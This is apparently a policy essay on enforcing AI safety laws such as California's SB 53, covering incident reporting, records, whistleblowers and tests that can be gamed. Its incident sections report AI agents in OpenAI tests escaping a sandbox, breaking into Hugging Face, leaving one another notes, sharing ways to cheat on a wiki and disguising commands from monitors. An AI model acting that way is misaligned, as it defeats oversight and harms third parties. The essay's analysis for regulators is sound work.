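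Legislators can also change who bears the burden of proof. Under SB 53, the state must prove its case against a developer, as is usual in civil suits. But according to the text reproduced in AGORA, the statute shifts the burden when an employee sues over retaliation. Once the employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Legislators could do something similar for safety duties, for example by letting a court presume that a developer never ran the required tests if it cannot produce the records.

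Five kinds of duty come up repeatedly in AI law, and they fare quite differently.

| Duty | Evidence a breach leaves | Who holds it | How someone could alter it | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own published plan | A mismatch between the plan and what staff did | The developer, apart from the plan itself | Reinterpret the plan or rewrite internal records | What the plan meant, and what staff did |
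| Meet a fixed requirement | A missing or failing result | The developer, the tester or the regulator | Give the tester a different model | That the result fell short |
| Report incidents | Traces of the incident, and no report | The developer, and sometimes a victim | Delete the developer's logs, but not the victim's | What happened, that it fits the definition, and when the developer discovered it |
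| Keep records | A gap | The developer | Write false entries from the start | The gap |
| Have a named officer certify facts | A signed statement that is untrue | The regulator has the statement, the developer most of the facts | Alter the facts behind it, but not the statement | That the statement was untrue |

### A plan that the developer wrote

SB 53 relies most heavily on the duty of developers to follow their own published plans, which is probably the hardest of these duties to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its own plan, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputes this. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Sam Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the framework's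 "high" category for cybersecurity risk. At that level the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous.

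Anyone can read the framework, and anyone can see that OpenAI released the model. The dispute is about what the framework meant and whether the model could work alone for long periods. OpenAI wrote the framework. It also judged the autonomy, using proxy tests and the opinions of its own experts, because it says it has no definitive test. The Midas Project countered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. That may be true, but SB 53 does not make a developer prove it. The Attorney General would have to prove that OpenAI broke its plan, against the plan's own author. (The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.)

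OpenAI may well be right about what it meant. But a developer that had skipped the safeguards could give the same answer, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Legislators could make it harder for developers to dispute what their frameworks require by making them publish, before releasing a model, any interpretation they intend to rely on. SB 53 instead gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, and a clarification may not count as a change. Legislators could also tell courts to read ambiguous terms in a framework against the developer that wrote it, as courts commonly read ambiguous insurance contracts against the insurer that drafted them.

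Developers that expect a court to hold every sentence against them would probably write fewer and vaguer ones, or move their detailed commitments into another document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents can help officials see which promises a company regards as legal commitments. It could also let a less scrupulous company shrink the part that binds it, unless the law sets minimum content.

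### The Hugging Face incident

Incident reporting looks more promising, because an incident leaves traces regardless of what the developer wrote in its plan. In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

This timeline comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with the usual safety filters off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. They worked in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and got software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised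 an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

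On 8 July agents were back on the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. Its staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, after they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the same credentials. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI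 (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face had found the intrusion first.

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, so nothing in this sequence suggests that it hid the break-in. It has also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it may have had no legal duty to tell anyone, which is awkward for a regulator.

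Nobody reported deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so under California's law the break-in could count as a critical safety incident only in the category for models that deceive their developer. The law exempts evaluations only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but a lawyer could argue that it does not, because the purpose of ExploitGym is to elicit hacking.

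The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) draws on an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would audit those transcripts. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors see. Even if a court called this deception, it would have to decide whether the deception had raised the risk of catastrophe.

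In Europe, the doubt is about the AI Act's exemption for research models. An internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and the exemption may well cover it. But a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part, and customers can buy the ordinary version. It is unclear whether a commercial model becomes a research model again when its developer uses it for research. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and in early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

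Even with a wider definition, drafters would still have to specify when the reporting period starts. Suppose SB 53 had required a report within 15 days of discovering that a model had got round the controls on its test environment. The deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face, if the period ran from the alert on 27 June. It would have been 20 July if the period ran from the discovery on 5 July, and 4 August if it ran from the day OpenAI made the connection. To get the earliest date, drafters would have to start the period when any employee or monitoring tool first records the facts, whether or not anyone senior understands them.

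### The wiki incident

Outsiders also found the next case. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, to share ways of cheating on tasks. Two researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. They linked the edits to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. OpenAI then confirmed the incident.

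According to a timeline that software developer Simon Willison based on the researchers' report, agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that visitors apparently linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki shortly before the activity stopped. The researchers inferred that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the edits. It called the episode a kind of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed, argued that the industry lacks a standard for reporting such incidents, and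 promised to publish its own framework.

OpenAI told the public about the wiki late, after Reuters had already reported it, but it is unclear whether OpenAI missed a legal deadline. No American law set one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived on time. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's incident categories cleanly, so Europe may not have required a report at all.

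OpenAI could not delete Hugging Face's server logs or the wiki's edit history. It has also described how Irregular, a company that tests its models, told it on 29 July that a misconfigured test had let models onto the public internet. Drafters can make use of such outside evidence by defining a reportable incident as any occasion, in testing or in use, when a model gains access to a computer system without the system owner's permission. Nobody would have to estimate damage or decide whether a model was being deceptive, and the system's owner would usually hold half the evidence. That definition covers the Hugging Face incident but probably not the wiki edits, since anyone may edit the wiki. To cover those, the law would need to include any activity outside the limits of a test, and the developer would hold most of the evidence of what those limits were.

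OpenAI has asked for a stronger law, a year after lobbying against SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company urged California to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting established developers if the rules eventually reached smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be needed.

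It is fair to worry that a monitoring duty would shield large developers from smaller competitors, but SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A bigger problem is that people can decide to carry on after a monitoring tool raises the alarm, as they did at OpenAI on 27 June. Unless the law also requires developers to record alarms and report the serious ones, a company can monitor its models faithfully without telling the state what it finds.

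### Records and signatures

SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of published documents, but it gives them no general duty to keep other records, such as test logs, alerts or the reasons for a decision. This is a missed opportunity, because a record-keeping duty is the easiest of the five to enforce. If the law requires an entry for every alert, a missing entry is itself a breach, and the state doesn't have to prove what the entry would have contained.

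Good records also help developers that want to check their own past. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed break-ins by its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Meta had made similar disclosures. Hochberg would also have developers report their fixes to an independent body, with independent checks of whether the fixes worked. His mathematical model suggests that penalising an AI model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat where it is not monitored.

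A developer could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log so that inspectors can detect later edits. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It does not disclose the log's contents, so trade secrets stay inside the company. However, a hash can't reveal entries that were already false when it was calculated, and the models themselves may now write some of these, as the disguised commands at OpenAI suggest.

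A named officer's signature adds evidence of who claimed to know what. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs of companies listed in the United States to personally certify their companies' financial reports. But a general certificate of AI safety would be nearly worthless. According to OpenAI's report, leaders of incident response did not know about the agents' message board in early July, although responders had linked the June alert to a message board. One of those leaders could have certified in good faith that agents were not secretly communicating.

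A better certificate requires the officer to check the facts before signing. It might read, "I have reviewed every alert from the test environment since my last certificate, and this is the complete list." If an alert is missing from the list, the statement is false even if the officer believed it was complete.

### Which developers a duty covers

A developer can escape all of these duties if it can hide that they apply to it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act determine who is covered by the model, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on the company instead. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

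Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training computation has become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, and it outperformed many larger models at coding. Computation is also getting harder to count, because it is unclear whether a developer should include what it used to generate artificial training data, a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that failed. Honest companies could answer differently, and a dishonest one could pick whichever answer kept it under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on dangerous abilities would be even worse, since it would reward developers for not looking for them.

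It is also easier to prove that a duty applies if it is triggered by a company's spending rather than by the computation used to train a model. The number of training operations is recorded mostly in the developer's own logs, whereas suppliers and banks hold invoices and records for a billion dollars of spending. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to incidents involving a frontier model, so after the Hugging Face break-in an official might first have had to establish how much computation went into an unreleased prototype. The official would not need to establish this if the duty applied to everything a large developer does.

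A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by putting $900 million into each of two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already look through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. SB 53 adds together the revenues of affiliates under common control, and a spending trigger could do the same with their spending. The more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that a company could build something dangerous while spending too little to be covered. It would be safer to cover any company that either spends enough or trains a large enough model, a combination they also mention. A developer would then have to falsify both its accounts and its training logs to avoid coverage.

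### Tests that a developer can game

When a fixed requirement is a test score, a developer may be able to pass without making its models any safer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can prevent this. Under the paper's ideal scheme, every non-compliant company chooses to stay out of the market and every compliant one chooses to enter.

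In their scheme, a company pays a fee to enter, and its test results determine how much it may then earn. Suppose the fee is $10 million and a company that passes earns $100 million. If a non-compliant model has at most a 10% chance of passing, its maker can expect to earn no more than 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million, which at best covers the fee. The maker of a compliant model with a 60% chance expects $60 million, so it enters. For non-compliant companies to gain nothing by entering, their models' chance of passing must be no higher than *C*/*R*, where *C* is the fee and *R* is the most a company can earn. The regulator presumes that a company is non-compliant, and the company bets its own money that it can show otherwise, so the regulator does not have to prove that anything is wrong with the model.

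Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. A model's "result" is the probability distribution over the evidence it would produce. "Convex" means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and "closed" means that results on the boundary of the set count as non-compliant.

The need for convexity follows from averaging. Suppose a company answers a share *λ* of requests with one non-compliant model and the rest with a second non-compliant model. If the two models would earn *a* and *b* on average, the mixture earns *λa* + (1 − *λ*)*b*. When neither *a* nor *b* exceeds the fee, the mixture's earnings can't either. So if the rule treats the mixture as compliant, the regulator cannot make entry worthwhile for the mixture without also making it worthwhile for at least one of the non-compliant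 models.

Many sensible-looking rules fail this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests in English and more than 75% in Spanish. If model A refuses 100% in English and 60% in Spanish, and model B does the reverse, both fail. But a developer that tosses a coin to send each request to A or B will refuse 80% in each language and pass, without improving either model. A tester who sees only the answers cannot distinguish this service from a single model that refuses 80% in both languages.

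A regulator that cares only about the average request could reasonably pass the mixed service, since it refuses 80% of the requests. Passing it is less reasonable if a thief could steal model A and use it alone, in Spanish.

The regulator could close the loophole by requiring the two scores to average more than 87.5%. A model that fails in one language cannot exceed that average even with a perfect score in the other, because (75 + 100)/2 = 87.5, and neither can any mixture of failing models. But the single model with 80% in both languages would then fail too. Singh and colleagues found that checklists usually force this choice between leaving a loophole and failing compliant models, because failing any one item makes a company non-compliant. They also simulated a regulator that compared a service with three prohibited patterns of results, one at a time. That regulator licensed a service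 that chose among the three patterns at random, while a regulator that tested against every mixture of them did not.

The theorem assumes that the company sells the same model it showed the tester and that it responds to expected profit. The fees could also be very large. If releasing a model is worth $20 billion and an unsafe one has a 5% chance of passing, the fee has to be at least $1 billion.

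### Box-ticking and excuses

A developer with a list of exact duties may do only what is listed and not consider other risks. OpenAI's test environment had isolation, network controls and monitoring, and might well have passed a checklist in June, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A broad duty to take reasonable care would also cover unforeseen failures, but it invites disputes like the one that followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the developer has the best information and can say that it did what the wording required.

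The same law can be broad about what a developer must achieve and precise about the evidence it must leave. It might require reasonable care in containing models during testing, and also require the developer to log every alert, have a named person write down why a test continued, and report within 72 hours if a model got into someone else's system. A careless developer could meet all of these specific requirements, but doing so would create the record a court needs to judge its care.

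Such a law would have required one of OpenAI's on-call staff to sign a reason for letting the test continue on 27 June, but it would not have required them to stop it. Staff who have to do this often will probably settle on a stock phrase, and an official who sees the same phrase under forty alerts will know to ask about those alerts.

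## Getting information from insiders

If an official finds the same stock phrase under forty alerts, the quickest way to learn what the alerts were about is to ask someone who was on call. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) defines a whistleblower programme as a central office that receives and investigates tips and gives people a reason to send them, such as money or protection. Its designers have to decide who may report, how sure those people must be, whom they may tell, how the office hides their identity, how it sorts the tips and what it pays. California and the EU have rules on most of these points, but neither pays for information, even though some of the best-placed witnesses at an AI developer could lose millions of dollars by reporting.

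### Who may report, and to whom

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add federal protection to the rules in California and Europe.

| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees | Employees, contractors and others who meet the company through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Any breach of law; for risk staff, also a danger of catastrophe | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to respond to a substantial danger |
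| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Whom they may tell | Government, supervisors, colleagues able to investigate | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, police, Congress, supervisors, colleagues able to act |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 | Set by national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
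| Reward | None | None | None |

The belief standard matters because one engineer rarely sees everything. An engineer may know about an incident and see no sign that the company reported it, but the company's lawyers may have filed a report without telling anyone. If the engineer had to be certain that the company hadn't reported it, they would need to ask around first, which would alert anyone hiding the incident. With a standard of reasonable cause, the engineer can go to the state and let officials check.

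LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's rules have two tiers. Any employee may report a breach of law, which now includes a false safety statement, an unreported incident or a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may report a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear whether this covers only a small safety team or also everyone who works on information security. The danger must also meet the law's threshold for catastrophe, and it is hard to calculate in advance whether it does. The first tier matters more for hidden non-compliance. It is broad, but its main gap is that it doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models for safety.

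In Europe, the Whistleblowing Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But as Kodama and Chen note, it gives enforceable rights only to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco must rely on signatories' promise in the Code of Practice not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Anyone can still send a tip through the AI Office's online tool.

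Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Act had not become law by late August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment its best chance of a vote. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, also has a section against retaliation.

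The bill's main advantage is that staff could report a serious danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether present law would have protected that employee.

The bill covers only violations of federal law, though, and the American duties that a developer might be secretly breaking are mostly in state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose extending it to state laws on AI. They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", because an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the whistleblower has no protection. Californian employees could still rely on their state's law. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law also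 covers contractors and some dangers that involve no violation of law, which partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

None of the American rules clearly covers the staff of outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation might notice that a developer had published only its good results, but the developer doesn't employ that researcher and often doesn't pay for the work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar gap until Congress amended it in 2010. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company rather than the company itself.

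### Hiding identities and sorting tips

SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel through which staff who manage risk can report anonymously. The company must give monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to its directors. LawAI points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to have a claim against retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no remedy for retaliation under that section.

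Anonymity also protects a source less when few people know the secret. If three people saw a failed test, a manager who hears that the state is asking about it has only three suspects. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking every developer for the same type of record at regular intervals, so that a request prompted by a tip looks like all the others. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an online platform, and protecting the office itself from hackers.

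Sorting tips is hard. Beri and Baker report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid 47 whistleblowers. The payments were mostly for tips from earlier years, so these figures give only a rough idea of a tipster's odds of being paid. By one count, the SEC has 30 to 50 people to sort the tips. Harry Markopolos, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, warned the SEC repeatedly from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud, but the SEC failed to act, and the scheme did not collapse until 2008.

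An AI office would supervise far fewer companies, but it would still need a good way to filter tips. Suppose it receives 1,000 tips, of which 20 are true, and its staff pass on 90% of the true ones and 5% of the rest. Investigators then get 18 true tips and 49 false ones, so about one in four is true, compared with one in fifty before sorting. Staff can do most of this sorting by asking whether the person was in a position to see what they describe, and whether they can name a record that would confirm it. The record-keeping duties described in the previous section make the second question easier to answer.

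### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker studied what makes people come forward. They drew a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project (an American organisation that supports whistleblowers) and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. When they could not establish a fact, they left it open and reported the total as a range. For example, employers retaliated against at least 17 and possibly as many as 20 of the 30 people (57% to 67%).

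At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. The average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Between a fifth and a third had taken part in the wrongdoing. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and where Beri and Baker could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. Two-thirds of the whistleblowers made a first report within a year of finding out. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside.

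At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Many also had other motives, including a grudge (at least 33%) and money (27%), although only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them. Retaliation included harassment (27% to 37%), unjust dismissal (20% to 30%) and death threats (four people). Whistleblowing damaged the careers of around half and improved those of at least 17%.

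Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Beri and Baker think this figure is misleading, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are unlikely to end up on a list of famous ones. They also admit that the sample contains only people who reported successfully, so it can't show how these people differ from witnesses who stayed silent or weren't believed, and that it is small. Even if the 30 were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%.

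They defend the 87% by saying that they compared several accounts of each case rather than taking whistleblowers at their word. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their top motives, even though all of them stood to gain financially. This is reasonable, but an organisation that supports whistleblowers has good reason to list admirable whistleblowers, and reading the listed cases carefully cannot correct for that.

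The figures on fear need similar care. Between 43% and 83% of the sample worried about retaliation, and between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act on their report, but everyone in the sample reported anyway. In the survey of federal employees described earlier, fear of reprisal did not significantly predict which witnesses had spoken up. Beri and Baker's cases are better evidence of what whistleblowers go through than of what would lead more people to report.

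### What paying for tips achieves

The United States has two large programmes that pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 25% if the government joins the suit and 25% to 30% if it does not.

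The best-known study of the effects of such payments is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health-care companies sell a lot to the government, so their staff can often sue under the False Claims Act. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the payments. The study gives a bleaker picture of retaliation than Beri and Baker do. Of the employees the economists could identify by name, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

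Bigger rewards seem to attract more tips without lowering their quality. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, and that the government joined a larger share of them and a larger share ended in settlement. Those shares should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly meritless.

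The evidence from securities law is less direct. Beri and Baker credit the SEC's whistleblower programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but nobody knows how many of the cases behind them the SEC would have found by itself. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and colleagues, found that cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Most of those cases predate the SEC's payments to whistleblowers, so the study is stronger evidence that insiders help enforcement than that paying them does.

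Employees of AI developers could sometimes use these programmes already. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of listed companies may have protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if they report securities fraud, and a company that lies to investors about safety might be committing such fraud. But a whistleblower who reported only a breach of SB 53 would receive no reward.

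### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been threatening to take money from former employees who criticised it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking almost $2 million of equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024, and added that the agreement forbade signatories even to mention that it existed.

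Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and had Altman's signature. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns.

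In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made staff waive their right to a whistleblower reward and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities certain things. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

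Even if Altman is right that OpenAI never took back any equity, the clause could still have kept departing employees quiet if they believed that it might. Such contracts can silence people even when the law makes them unenforceable. The federal bill would stop an employer from using a contract to defeat a whistleblower's rights, but Gitau and colleagues point out that many people never use those rights because they believe the contract and keep quiet. They recommend copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans any action to impede a report to the SEC, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce the rule without finding an employee who was actually silenced. SB 53 already does part of this by banning developers from making contracts that prevent risk staff from reporting to the authorities.

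Such a ban is unusually easy to enforce because the evidence is a standard document that every departing employee has seen. A regulator could require each developer to file its exit agreement once a year, then ask a few former employees whether it matches the one they were given.

### Whether reporting is worth it

Suppose a researcher has equity and future earnings worth $5 million and thinks there is a 60% risk of losing all of it after reporting a breach. The expected loss is $3 million. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. If California paid the researcher 30% of that fine, the top of the SEC's range for whistleblower awards, the reward would be $300,000. The researcher would be $2.7 million worse off on average, even if the tip were certain to lead to the maximum fine.

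Legislators can change the result by raising the fine or protecting the equity. The table assumes that $4 million of the $5 million is equity, and that protecting it leaves only the other $1 million at risk.

| Fine | Equity protected? | Reward (30%) | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $0.3 million | $3 million | −$2.7 million |
| $10 million | No | $3 million | $3 million | 0 |
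| $1 million | Yes | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | −$0.3 million |
| $10 million | Yes | $3 million | $0.6 million | +$2.4 million |

Protecting the researcher's equity makes almost as much difference as multiplying the fine by ten, and it costs the state nothing. Even with both measures, if a tip has only a 20% chance of leading to the fine, the expected reward in the last row falls to $600,000 and the researcher just breaks even by reporting.

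The 60% risk is probably too pessimistic. It matches the share of Beri and Baker's sample who suffered any kind of retaliation, but only 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed. With a 25% risk, the expected loss without protection is $1.25 million, which is still four times the reward on a $1 million fine. A researcher with a strong enough conscience will report anyway, as people in the sample did. The reward is for researchers who are nearly as troubled but have financial commitments such as a mortgage.

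Existing remedies do not deal well with equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that show median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The federal bill would give a whistleblower who wins a case double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts disagree about unvested shares. If a court counted only salary, an engineer on median pay would receive about $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity. They would also protect the immigration status of staff on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country along with their job.

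Any such protection depends on proving why the employer acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for raising those concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. In California, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Gitau and colleagues propose adding the same rule to the federal bill, along with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. LawAI notes that California's $10,000 fine is unlikely to deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit might.

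Rewards also shouldn't exceed the fine. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a breach, report it, pay the fine and split the difference. Beri and Baker suggest paying a somewhat higher share of the fine than the SEC does, unless fines are large enough to make the SEC's rate attractive. They also suggest paying less, or nothing, to people such as auditors whose job is to find breaches.

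### Leniency for the first to confess

The people who carried out a hidden breach know the most about it, but they also risk punishment if they confess. Competition authorities deal with this by offering leniency. Under American policy since 1993, the first member of a cartel (a group of companies that secretly fix prices) to confess can escape criminal prosecution, and so can its employees who cooperate. A separate policy covers individuals who confess on their own. Those who confess later get much less leniency. In 1999 the drug company Rhône-Poulenc confessed first to fixing vitamin prices and escaped a fine, while its partner Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million.

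Leniency works by making conspirators afraid of one another. Suppose two managers hide a failed safety test. Each would pay a personal penalty of $2 million if the state found out, and there is a 10% chance that it will do so without a confession. The first to confess pays no penalty but loses a career worth $500,000. A manager who is certain the other won't confess will keep quiet, because the expected penalty is 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000, which is less than $500,000. But if the manager thinks the other will confess first with probability *q*, the expected cost of silence, in millions of dollars, is 2*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 1.8*q*. This is more than 0.5 when *q* exceeds one-sixth, so the manager then does better to confess.

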